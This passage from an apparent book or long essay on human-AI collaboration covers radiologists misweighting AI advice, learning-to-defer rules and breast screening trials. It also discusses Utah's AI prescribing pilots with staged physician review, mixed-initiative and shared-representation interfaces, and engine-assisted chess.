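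Underweighting alone would be fairly harmless. A radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the correct belief, so any decision that changes as a result changes for the better. But double counting can move a belief in the wrong direction. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a disease. A radiologist examines a faint shadow, dismisses it, and gives the patient a 10 per cent chance of having the disease. The AI's estimate is 40 per cent. If that estimate is based only on the same shadow, the radiologist should stay at 10 per cent. With the estimated weights, the radiologist moves to about 19 per cent.

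The researchers sorted the readings by whether a person who double counts should gain or lose from the AI's prediction. In the quarter of readings where the theory predicts a gain, the radiologists' error fell by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 22 per cent where it predicts a loss, the error rose by 0.042, and in the remaining half, where the theory allows either, it rose by 0.032. Weighted by their frequency, these changes almost exactly cancel, which explains why the predictions brought no overall benefit.

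Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's reading. When the AI was confident that a disease was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who had seen its prediction. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. Radiologists also took about 4 per cent longer with the AI. The best policy therefore gives most cases to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs much more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, usually without the AI.

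This conclusion depends on the errors persisting. The researchers calculated that many more cases would go to radiologists with AI if the radiologists combined the evidence correctly. The participants had seen instructions and 50 examples of the AI's output, which is little compared with years of daily use. The AI dates from 2019, and radiologists might have less to add to a newer one. But a better model would not stop double counting, because that is an error in the person's reasoning. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also found underweighting, and people who thought the AI more accurate gave it more weight.

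Daily use does change behaviour. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year only 12 per cent.

That change could mean that they had learned when the AI was reliable, or that they had stopped checking. Either would raise agreement rates, so the rates alone can't show which happened. Follow-up scans provide some evidence. Where radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice and the patient had another scan within 30 days, radiologist and AI agreed in 54 per cent of cases that the new scan showed no clot. Some clots may have dissolved with treatment, but others may never have existed.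 Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's reported clots and others almost none, so a remedy designed for the average radiologist would suit few of them.

### A rule that assigns the case

Deferral takes the choice of whom to trust away from the person who receives the advice. An older method, rejection learning, lets a machine decline to answer when its confidence is low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that this ignores how accurate the person who answers instead is. If a machine is unsure about melanomas that lack the usual dark pigment, but doctors are even worse at recognising them, passing these cases to a doctor leads to more errors.

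Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best rule exactly for the case where all mistakes count equally. For a case with features x, such as the pixels of an image, send it to the person if

P(person is right | x) ≥ P(machine's best answer is right | x)

and let the machine decide otherwise. The vertical bar means "given", so both probabilities refer to cases that look like this one to the machine. The person may know more than x contains. The rule takes this into account only through the person's success rate, since it has to choose before the person has looked.

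Three invented skin lesions show how this differs from relying on the machine's confidence. The last column gives the result of passing a case to the doctor whenever the machine's confidence is below 80 per cent.

| Lesion | Machine's chance of being right | Doctor's chance of being right | Deferral sends it to | The confidence rule sends it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dark mole | 96% | 90% | Machine | Machine |
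| Lesion without pigment | 60% | 55% | Machine | Doctor |
| Lesion beside an old scar | 88% | 94% | Doctor | Machine |

The machine keeps the mole because it is more accurate than the doctor on moles. It also keeps the lesion without pigment, although its confidence is low, because the doctor would probably do worse. The lesion beside the scar goes to the doctor, although the machine's confidence is fairly high, because doctors do better on lesions of that kind. If the three types are equally common, deferral is right in 83 per cent of cases, the machine alone in 81 per cent, and the doctor alone and the confidence rule each in about 80 per cent.

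The rule can also account for the doctor's time. If the hospital treats a doctor's reading as equivalent to a tenth of a mistake, the doctor's 94 per cent counts as 84, and the rule leaves the lesion beside the scar to the machine as well.

In practice, these probabilities aren't known in advance, so a program has to learn them from past cases for which it has the features, the correct answer and the person's answer. Madras and colleagues train a model with two outputs, a prediction and a probability of passing the case to the person. The training penalty depends on the model's error if it keeps the case and on the person's error if it passes the case on. The model therefore learns to pass on cases where the person's answer is likely to result in a smaller penalty than its own.

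Mozannar and Sontag found that their version of this method could fail badly. In one test it never learned to defer, because the model's errors on its training images shrank towards zero while the person's stayed the same. Their own method adds "defer" to the list of possible answers. For each training case, the penalty is

−log(score for the correct answer) − log(score for "defer"), with the second term included only if the person was right

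The scores for all the answers, including "defer", must add up to 1. Each training case raises the score of the correct answer, and also raises the score of "defer" if the person got the case right. With enough data, each answer's score settles at the probability that it is correct, divided by one plus the person's chance of being right. The score of "defer" settles at the person's chance of being right, divided by the same number. Because the divisor is the same, picking the highest score reproduces the rule. For the lesion beside the scar, the machine's best answer would score 0.88/1.94, or about 0.45, and "defer" would score 0.94/1.94, or about 0.48, so the machine would defer.

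Learning both tasks together also lets the machine specialise, so a small model can use less of its limited capacity on cases that the person handles well. In a test with 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who was perfect on half of the categories, joint learning scored 70 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for a method that estimated each partner's reliability separately.

With answers based on real people's labels, the gain was smaller. The simulated average person classified about 95.2 per cent of small photographs correctly, and the deferral system 96.3 per cent. The machine decided about half of the images and got 99.2 per cent of those right, so the person had only about half as many to look at.

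Deferral can also make the combined system less fair than either partner, which testing them separately would not reveal. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often tweets in African-American English and other tweets were wrongly flagged as offensive. The rate for African-American English was higher by 0.23 with the machine alone, by 0.03 with a simulated person, and by 0.45 with a system that sent each tweet to whichever of the two it estimated to be more reliable.

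### Breast screening

The largest tests of using AI to allocate experts' work have been in breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's national programme, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, so it advised the radiologists as well as allocating their work.

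Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) published the final results, covering almost 106,000 women, in the Lancet. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* summarised the earlier results, which showed 29 per cent more cancers detected and 44 per cent less reading work. Detecting more cancers is not always a benefit, because some tumours would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better test of whether screening misses dangerous ones.

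| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women given the all-clear) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI. Newspapers reported this as a reduction, but chance could easily produce such a difference, which amounts to roughly 82 cancers against 93 in groups of about 53,000 women each. The trial was designed to show that the AI-supported method was not appreciably worse, and it did. The improvement in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). The AI group also had 27 per cent fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, according to AusDoc.

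The German study PRAIM was larger but not randomised. Nora Eisemann and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the AI. The AI marked mammograms it classified as clearly normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

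In PRAIM, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 per cent after statistical adjustment. Screening with AI did not recall more women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3 without it). Because radiologists chose when to use the AI, they may have used it on different kinds of mammograms, and the adjustment can correct only for differences that the researchers measured. PRAIM's findings are more convincing because the randomised Swedish trial had results in the same direction.

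Unlike ordinary advice, the safety net comes only after the radiologist has formed an opinion, and only if the AI strongly disagrees. The radiologist therefore makes the first reading without the AI's influence and is prompted to reconsider only the cases where a second look is most likely to matter.

Neither study tested the AI alone, so neither can establish synergy. But in MASAI, the AI-supported method did at least as well as two radiologists without AI, with much less human work. In both studies the AI allocated the radiologists' time and also advised them, so the studies can't separate the effects of the two.

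### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot that began in Utah in autumn 2026 goes further and lets a machine decide without a doctor. An AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults after analysing photographs of their faces and a medical questionnaire. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and that physicians will review its prescriptions in three stages.

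*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot that reduces physician oversight in stages. In the first stage, limited to 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. In the third, physicians check only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments, and the pilot ends in October 2027.

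*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot also has a simple deferral rule, which sends patients with severe or complex acne to a human doctor. The rule limits the AI to cases where a mistake would probably do little harm, instead of comparing its accuracy with the doctor's. This is a reasonable way to begin when nobody has the records to make that comparison well.

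Reviewing prescriptions for 100 patients can reveal a frequent fault but not a rare one. If physicians found no harmful prescription among the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100. Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. But agreement is an imperfect measure of quality, because a physician who sees the AI's choice before forming an opinion may approve it out of automation bias.

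Another Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, relaxes human review in stages, based on how often physicians agree with the AI. Physicians can switch to reviewing decisions after the fact only once they have agreed with more than 98 per cent of those on the first 250 requests, and to reviewing monthly samples only once they have agreed with more than 99 per cent of those on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The AI must also pass a patient to a human clinician if the patient asks or if it detects certain warning signs, such as suicidal thoughts.

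Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The board feared that the AI would authorise renewals without enough clinical oversight. In its reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the state Department of Commerce pointed to safeguards in the final agreement and promised to involve the board more in future.

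### Comparing the arrangements

These arrangements put human judgement at different points, so they fail in different ways.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What it depends on | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Person | The person can tell good advice from bad | The person copies a mistake, ignores a correction or counts evidence twice |
| Deferral | Person or machine, as the rule directs | Records of both partners' accuracy on similar cases | The rule picks the wrong partner, and the other never sees the case |
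| Allocating readers by risk score, as in MASAI | One or two people | The machine's score reflects the risk | A cancer with a low score gets only one reader |
| Review afterwards, as in Utah's later stages | Machine | Reviewers can find mistakes and reverse them | Harm occurs before the review, or the sample misses it |

Advice has the highest potential performance, because both partners look at every case and either could correct the other. The radiology experiment and the average result that Vaccaro and colleagues found suggest that people often fall well short of that potential. Deferral has lower potential, because when it assigns a case to the wrong partner, nobody sees the other's answer, and the assignment cannot use a fact that the person would notice only by looking at the case. However, it prevents either partner from spoiling the other's decision.

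The better arrangement therefore depends on how well people use advice in the job at hand. Agarwal and colleagues make the most direct comparison, but they calculated the results of their deferral policy from the experimental data rather than running it in a hospital. Radiologists might read cases differently if they knew they would see only the ones that were difficult for the AI.

### The records that deferral needs

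A common objection to deferral is that it requires data on human performance that hardly anyone has. Hospitals keep diagnoses but often not each doctor's opinion, and the correct diagnosis may never become known. Madras and colleagues had so much trouble getting records of real decisions that they tested their method on partly simulated data.

In the example, the doctor is right 94 per cent of the time on lesions beside scars and the machine 88 per cent. A study would need about 350 such lesions, each with a known diagnosis, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. A clinic may not see that many in a decade, and the rule needs a similar comparison for every other type of case.

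One way to manage with fewer records per person is to pool the records of many people. Madras and colleagues suggest this because experts tend to make similar mistakes. Pooling works poorly where experts differ as much as the radiologists in the embolism study did.

Another approach is to predict where a person would go wrong. Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for only 5,000 of their 55,000 training images and used a second model to guess where a person would have erred on the rest. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports that about 50 labelled cases per expert closed most of the gap to a system with full records. But the experts were simulated, and the method needs each expert's first labels to be consistently right or consistently wrong on a given type of case, which real doctors' labels seldom are.

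Even good records of accuracy go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines 2,571 online workers who each labelled 200 small photographs. Their accuracy averaged about 95 per cent, but some workers' accuracy changed considerably within one session. One worker improved over the first images, was almost perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. Over longer periods, people gain experience or lose skills they no longer practise. The machine also changes with every new version, but engineers can easily measure its accuracy again by rerunning it on old cases, whereas it is impractical to have a radiologist reread ten thousand mammograms for each new measurement.

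Deferral also limits the data it depends on, because once the machine handles all the ordinary moles, no new records show how well doctors would have done on them. The usual solution is to send a random sample of cases to both the machine and a doctor, much as Utah's physicians will check a sample of prescriptions. But with a 5 per cent sample, collecting 350 examples of a lesion that makes up 1 per cent of the caseload would take 700,000 patients. Deferral rules used in practice are therefore likely to stay coarse. MASAI's rule used only the machine's score, not a record of each radiologist's accuracy, so it could not send a mammogram to the radiologist best able to read it.

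## Interfaces in which both partners can work

Advice and deferral suit work made up of separate cases with right answers, such as reading X-rays, but much skilled work is not like that. Someone designing a safer helmet has to decide what the problem is, try something, see what is wrong with it and change it, perhaps dozens of times. A machine can help with such work only if the person can hand it something half-finished and get back something they can keep working on.

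Whether a person and a machine can both work on a problem depends on the interface between them, which includes what information passes between them, what each can change and when each may act. A display of machine output runs mostly one way. For example, when a satellite navigation system speaks directions, a driver who knows that a road is closed can only ignore them. A shared representation is a form of the problem that both partners can read and change, such as a map on which the driver can drag the route away from the closed road and the program then recalculates the rest.

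*Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, a survey on decision systems for clinics, argues that partners can combine their contributions effectively only if the interaction lets them detect and deal with differences in how they see the situation. Even an accurate display can leave such differences hidden, because it doesn't tell the machine what the person knows.

### Licklider's prerequisites

Licklider listed what symbiosis would need, and in 1960 engineers had built very little of it. Most of it now exists.

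| Prerequisite | Position in 1960 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time sharing | A large computer was too fast and too costly to serve one person | Met |
| Memory | Storing much of a technical literature would take billions of bits and perhaps billions of dollars | Met; a phone holds far more |
| Finding things in memory | Computers needed ways to retrieve items by name or pattern without searching one by one | Met |
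| Language | Computers needed every step spelled out in order | Largely met by language models |
| Speech | Machines recognised ten spoken digits with 98 per cent accuracy; he wanted about 2,000 words | Met |
| A common surface for writing and drawing | Most computers offered little better than an electric typewriter | The equipment exists, but many systems make little use of it |

Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle. He observed that people give each other goals, but had to give computers a course to follow. People travelling from Boston to Los Angeles, for example, don't set out with every turn written down. He saw two ways to let people give computers goals: programs that work out their own procedures, and ready-made pieces of program that a person can call by name. Today's AI agents, programs that carry out many steps towards a goal, use both. A language model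 chooses the procedure and calls ready-made tools to carry it out.

Licklider wanted a person and a computer to draw graphs and write notes to each other on a common display. The person would sketch a curve or a rough table, the computer would redraw it precisely, and the person could correct the computer's data in the same place. He also mentioned laboratory experiments in which teams coordinated better by looking at one large display than by working at separate consoles linked through a computer. Touchscreens and shared documents made all this possible years ago, but people usually work with a language model by exchanging messages in a chat window, where the work soon scrolls out of sight.

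### The features that nobody can list

McCaffrey and Spector designed a shared representation for inventors. They start from the idea that if a solvable problem has long gone unsolved, people must be overlooking something about it, which they call an obscure feature. They borrow Nietzsche's definition of a feature as an effect of an object's interaction with something else. For example, a light plastic chair has the feature "can serve as an oar" only for someone in a canoe who has lost the oars. An inventor can therefore look for new features by bringing together things that have not interacted before.

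They then argue that the features of an object are not computably enumerable. A set is computably enumerable if a program running forever could list its members, reaching each one eventually. If people keep inventing new kinds of object without end, our chair could interact with any selection of them. An endless list has too many possible selections for any program to list, even if it ran forever.

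This argument fails as stated. There are too many selections to list only if infinite selections are included, and no real interaction involves infinitely many objects. Given the list of objects, a program can list every selection from the first object, then from the first two, then from the first three, and so on, so that each finite selection eventually appears.

McCaffrey and Spector's second argument is that nobody can list all the ways in which even two objects can meet. A coffee cup and a draughts piece can touch at any angle, speed or temperature, and these quantities are continuous. A program could still list their values at any finite level of precision, which would cover every difference an instrument could detect. But McCaffrey and Spector rightly point out that small differences sometimes matter a great deal, as when water is about to boil.

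The practical version of the argument is much better. The United States had issued about 10 million patents by 2015. With that many kinds of object, there are about 8 × 10³² ways to choose up to five of them. McCaffrey and Spector give 10²⁷, which understates their case. Even if checking each choice took a single operation, the fastest supercomputer of 2015 would have needed roughly 780 million years to check them all.

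None of this gives people an advantage, because they can't check 8 × 10³² combinations either. A good inventor doesn't need the whole list, just as a good chess player doesn't need a list of every possible game. If both partners can search only a tiny part of a huge space, working together helps only if they tend to search different parts. A theorem about the size of the space can't establish that they do, because it depends on how people and machines actually search. McCaffrey and Spector assume that the two have different blind spots, though they concede that these are probably correlated, since people build the machines.

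Their third argument concerns effects that no existing theory predicts. Astronomers found that clusters of galaxies were moving too fast for their visible mass. No program could have derived this from the theories of the day, so someone had to observe it. McCaffrey gives a more everyday example in his newspaper article, where makers of phone cases dropped phones on hard surfaces instead of relying on simulations. This is a good argument for experiments, but it doesn't show that humans must do them, since a robot can also drop phones.

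McCaffrey and Spector remark in passing that no physical effect is useful in itself. A draughts piece leaning against a cup might hold a chip in place while the glue dries, or show whose cup it is, but it is useful only because somebody wants one of those things. This is a better argument for including people, and it rests on their authority over goals.

### A diagram for two partners

The design has two parts, a simple grammar and a diagram. In the grammar, a goal is one or more desired effects. An effect consists of a verb, a noun phrase and any number of prepositional phrases, as in "reduce vibrations over 1800 Hz". A feature is an effect, an adjective or a noun phrase. People find such phrases natural, and the software of the time could process them because their form is regular.

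The diagram starts with the goal at the top and the available objects at the bottom. Goals grow downwards as someone rephrases them more specifically, and objects grow upwards as someone adds their parts and features. Interactions go in the middle. When a chain of interactions connects the bottom to the top, the partners have a possible solution.

McCaffrey and Spector demonstrate this with a puzzle from psychology experiments. The solver must fasten two three-pound steel rings together in a figure of eight, using only a long candle, a match and a two-inch cube of steel. Most people try to stick the rings together with melted wax, which is too weak.

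| Partner | Contribution to the diagram |
|---|---|
| Person | Enters the goal "fasten ring to ring" and the available objects |
| Program | Adds more specific verbs under "fasten", including weld, staple, clip and tie |
| Program | Asks whether the candle has parts |
| Person | Enters "wax" and "wick" |
| Program | Asks whether the word "wick" implies a use |
| Person | Notices that it implies burning, and describes the wick more neutrally as "string" |
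| Program | Finds "tie" both under the goal and among the uses of string, and suggests tying the rings with the wick |
| Person | Scrapes the wax off against the edge of the steel cube |

People usually see the answer as soon as they type "string". The program counters two human weaknesses. People can think of only about eight synonyms for a typical verb, while the electronic dictionary WordNet lists 61 specific ways to fasten things. People also tend to see only an object's usual function, a tendency called functional fixedness, which the program's questions are meant to break. The person supplies a fact missing from the program's description of a candle.

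That exchange is now one-sided, because a current language model was trained on plenty of text about wicks and string and can work through the two questions without a person. The human weaknesses in the example remain, but the machine's weakness has largely gone. A new example would need a person who knows something that nobody has written down.

Evidence that the method works is limited. In an earlier experiment by McCaffrey, people who had learned to ask the two questions solved 67 per cent more fixedness problems than a control group. This supports the technique, but people can use it without a computer, so the experiment did not test the partnership between human and machine.

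*Cahoots* (McCaffrey, Krishnamurty and Lin, 2014) described an earlier version of the whole system, which individuals tried on paper and groups tried with sticky notes and string on a wall. They reported that the diagram was easy to understand, that it showed at a glance how close a problem was to a solution, and that no one person could dominate the session. McCaffrey and colleagues called these claims subjective and left controlled comparisons with brainstorming to future research. McCaffrey and Spector likewise planned to run experiments once they had finished the software.

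The inventors tried the method on a real problem, concussion in American football. Software turned "reduce concussions" into many related phrases, and a web search suggested that few people had explored one of them, "repel energy". This led to the idea of magnetising all helmets with the same pole facing outwards, so that they repel each other. In early tests with models, the helmets slowed down and head-on collisions became glancing blows. When the inventors approached the patent office, they learned that someone else had submitted the same idea a few weeks earlier. This suggests that the method can produce an idea worth patenting, but not that it produces more of them than a person or a program would alone.

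### When a program should interrupt

A shared representation does not determine who should act next. In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether to build agents that act on a user's behalf or tools that the user controls directly. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed combining the two in mixed-initiative interfaces, where either the person or the program can take the next step. His 12 principles include allowing for uncertainty about what the user wants, choosing the right moment to act, limiting the harm from wrong guesses, and letting the user start, stop or refine the program's work.

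The central principle is that a program should act only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Let p be the probability that the user wants a certain service. Let B be the benefit of providing it if they do, and C the cost of providing it if they don't, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that p must exceed

C / (B + C)

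The program can also ask before acting. A question wastes less of the user's time than an unwanted action, but is a little worse than doing what the user wanted without asking. Suppose the outcomes have the following values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Program's choice | User wants the service | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |

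With these values, the program should do nothing if p is below 29 per cent, ask if p is between 29 and 86 per cent, and act if p is above 86 per cent. If the user is concentrating hard, which lowers the value of an unwanted question or action by a further 0.2, the program should not ask until p reaches 44 per cent.

Horvitz built these ideas into LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate from the text of an email whether the reader would want to schedule something. If it acted, it filled in an appointment for the user to correct. When it couldn't identify the day, it opened the calendar at the likely week instead of making a poor guess. It also waited before offering help, because Horvitz had found that users wanted more time with longer messages. If the user didn't answer its question, an animated character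 made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

Horvitz described the design but did not test whether LookOut saved its users time. The rule also depends on accurate inputs. A program that overestimates p will bother people too often even if it follows the rule exactly. Later work tried to replace assumed costs with measured ones. *Learning and Reasoning About Interruption*, for instance, presents methods for estimating from data the cost of interrupting a particular user.

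### Heer's shared representations

Two decades after LookOut, the computer scientist Jeffrey Heer argued in *Agency plus Automation* (2019) that the long-standing focus on full automation neglects designs in which computers enrich people's intellectual work. He recommended shared representations, which express a task in a form that people and algorithms can both use, together with a model that predicts what the person may want to do next. He described three systems built this way, for cleaning data, exploring data and translating text.

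In Wrangler, a data-cleaning system, the user highlights part of a messy table, such as the year in a column of dates. The program predicts which changes the user might want and shows a preview of the table after each one. The user picks a change or adjusts it, and the program records the choice as a line of code in a small language made for this purpose. Because that language contains only operations on tables, the program has few possibilities to rank, and the user can reread the finished script and run it on next month's data.

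Heer (2018) reported in *Agency + Automation*, a talk on the same ideas, that Wrangler reduced the time people needed to specify changes. Its suggestions worked well for tasks people found hard, such as writing patterns to extract text, but people did better than the system with arbitrary formulas. Users liked suggestions that responded to something they had just done, but often ignored unprompted help. This fits Horvitz's account, since a user's action is strong evidence of what they want.

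Voyager, a system for exploring data, suggests charts related to the one a person is looking at. Its users saw more than four times as many combinations of variables as people using existing tools, and interacted with more than twice as many. It is less clear whether they reached better conclusions, because anyone who looks at enough charts will find some patterns due to chance. One user liked the suggestions but worried about them: "it's also spoiling that I start thinking less."

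*Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation* (Spence Green, Heer and colleagues, 2014) compared two interfaces to similar translation software. Professional translators either corrected a finished machine translation or wrote their own while the machine suggested how to continue. Correcting was faster, but the interactive method produced better translations, so the better interface, at least with the software of 2014, depended on whether the client cared more about speed or quality. The machine also improved more when the researchers retrained it on the interactive translations than on the corrected ones.

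### The same model behind different interfaces

Translation software has improved a lot since then, but the design of that experiment is still the right one. If two groups use the same model through different interfaces, any difference in their results must come from the interface. In *DirectGPT*, Damien Masson and colleagues (2024) added a layer to ChatGPT that let people point to the part of a text, program or drawing they wanted to change, which is quicker than describing it. People using it worked 50 per cent faster than people using ChatGPT's ordinary chat, with half as many prompts, and the prompts were 72 per cent shorter.

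That study concerned editing, where people know what they want. *Cocoa*, by Kevin Feng and colleagues, which first appeared in December 2024, deals with open-ended research. A researcher and an agent write a plan together in a document. Either can add or change steps, and the researcher decides which steps to do and which to assign to the agent. Sixteen researchers tried it in a laboratory, and seven more used it in their own projects. The shared plan made the agent easier to steer than a strong chat interface did, and was no harder to use. The study does not establish that this greater control led to better research.

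An editable plan helps only if the person can tell what is wrong with it. Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people use an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. They varied whether people took part in making the plan and in carrying it out. The agent worked well when the plan was good and people were involved where needed while it was carried out. But people also put misplaced trust in plans that only looked plausible, so the problem of appropriate reliance applies to an agent's plans as well as its answers.

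In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Kevin Pu and colleagues (2025) studied Horvitz's question with a modern programming assistant. Eighteen programmers used three versions. The first helped only when prompted, the second also offered help unprompted, and the third did this and also showed what it was working on and where in the code. Unprompted help made the programmers more efficient but disrupted their work, and showing the assistant's activity reduced the disruption. An interface can therefore make interruptions less disruptive as well as less frequent.

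These experiments compare interfaces with one another, so they can't establish synergy. *Collaborative Gym* (2024), by Yijia Shao and colleagues, comes closer by comparing agents that work with people to agents that work alone. When the collaborative agents delivered a result, users preferred it to the autonomous agent's in 86 per cent of comparisons for travel planning, 74 per cent for analysing tables and 66 per cent for writing about related research. The ranking makes sense because a traveller has preferences the agent can't know without asking. But people may also favour work they helped to shape, and the comparison doesn't include people working alone.

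A test of *Magentic-UI* (2025), a Microsoft interface for planning and working with a web-browsing agent, supports the same conclusion. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues used a language model to play the user and gave it extra information about each task. The agent correctly answered 30 per cent of a set of difficult questions on its own and 52 per cent with the simulated user. The interface evidently allows a user to pass useful information to the agent, but the test did not show whether a busy person would do so at the right moment.

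### Whether natural language is enough

The main objection to building special interfaces is that language models have made them unnecessary. McCaffrey and Spector needed a grammar because the software of their time could not process ordinary English. Heer's small language for tables partly met the same need. A person can now type "use the second column for the dates, but leave out the ones from the pilot study", and a model will usually do it. On this view, the best representation for people and machines to share is the ordinary language people already use with each other.

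The objection is right that software no longer needs a person to phrase goals as verb, noun and preposition, and any interface that still requires this wastes the person's time. But the diagram also helped the person. It kept every goal and abandoned idea in view, so that nobody had to remember them, and it let someone correct one entry without restating the rest. People's memory is just as limited when they work with a language model. *DirectGPT* suggests that even when a model understands English well, people struggle to describe in words what they could easily point to.

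In *Goals as First-Class Abstractions in Human-AI Collaboration*, Tankelevitch and Rintel (2026) review commercial work tools and find that these help people track goals but not work out what the goals are, agree on them or use them in context. They want goals to become explicit objects that guide the work of both people and agents, and they think natural language makes this easier, since a model can help draw the goals out of a conversation. This would reverse the objection, because people would use language to build the shared representation rather than as a substitute for it.

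The limits of text are clearest in long agent runs. An agent may search dozens of pages and write, run and revise code before anyone looks, and the full record can be much longer than the result. Will Epperson and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, interviewed five developers who build teams of agents. Even these experts had difficulty finding errors by reading long agent conversations. The researchers built a tool that shows an overview of the run and lets the user return to an earlier message, edit it and restart from there. In a study with 14 participants, the ability to go back proved important for finding and fixing faults.

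Many users respond to long runs by approving fewer steps and watching the agent more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its programming agent let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. The interruptions suggest that experienced users were still paying attention, but don't show how many mistakes they missed.

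A calculation like Horvitz's can help decide how often a person should check an agent's work. Suppose the agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and an uncaught mistake leads to two hours of rework. A block of ten steps then contains a mistake about 9.6 per cent of the time. If a person checking the block would spot it half the time, the check saves 0.096 × 0.5 × 120 minutes, or just under 6 minutes on average, and is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. A clearer interface that raised the chance of spotting the mistake to 90 per cent would increase the saving to about 10 minutes, and would probably make the check quicker too. But if the agent improved to 99.9 per cent per step, even the better check would save only about one minute.

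This may be why some researchers favour fewer checks. According to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, John Horton and Peyman Shahidi have found that grouping an agent's tasks together, with human input at the start and end, is most efficient. That arrangement needs good ways to state the goal and inspect the result, but hardly any shared workspace in between.

Delegating a whole task to an agent works best when the person knows at the start what they want. Someone ordering a standard financial report usually does, but someone designing a house may discover only from the third sketch that they care more about morning light than about a large kitchen. If the agent has already finished the drawings, the budget and the planning application by then, the work may not suit the person even though it contains no mistake that a check could catch.

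## Chess played by humans together with engines

It is easier to find out what a person adds to a machine in chess than in design or research, where people may discover what they want partway through. In chess the goal is fixed and every game ends with a score. People have played serious games with engine assistance since 1998, so the record covers almost thirty years of improving machines.

### León, 1998

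In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year he tried a format he called "advanced chess", in which each player has an engine as a partner. He played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had an hour per game and a PC at the board running an engine of his choice.

Kasparov and Topalov drew 3–3 in a match in which both used engines. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without them. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) attributes the closer result to both players using engines to check for blunders, which removed his advantage in calculating tactics.

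That is levelling, in which a tool open to both players gives more help to the player who calculates less well. It isn't evidence of synergy, because no engine played alone in León, so nobody could compare a pair with its own engine. Even the levelling is uncertain after only ten games. If Kasparov's seven points from the two matches are treated as seven wins and three losses in random order, the first four games would all be wins about one time in six.

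Kasparov also felt that creativity mattered more once the engine handled the calculation. The score doesn't support this, unless Topalov was equally creative. But both men had so little time to consult their engines that the match was a poor test of the idea, and Kasparov admits the games were far from perfect.

### The freestyle tournaments

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that anyone could enter, alone or in a team, with any computers they liked. The prize money attracted several groups of strong grandmasters. By Kasparov's account, humans with engines dominated even the strongest computers. Hydra, a special-purpose chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

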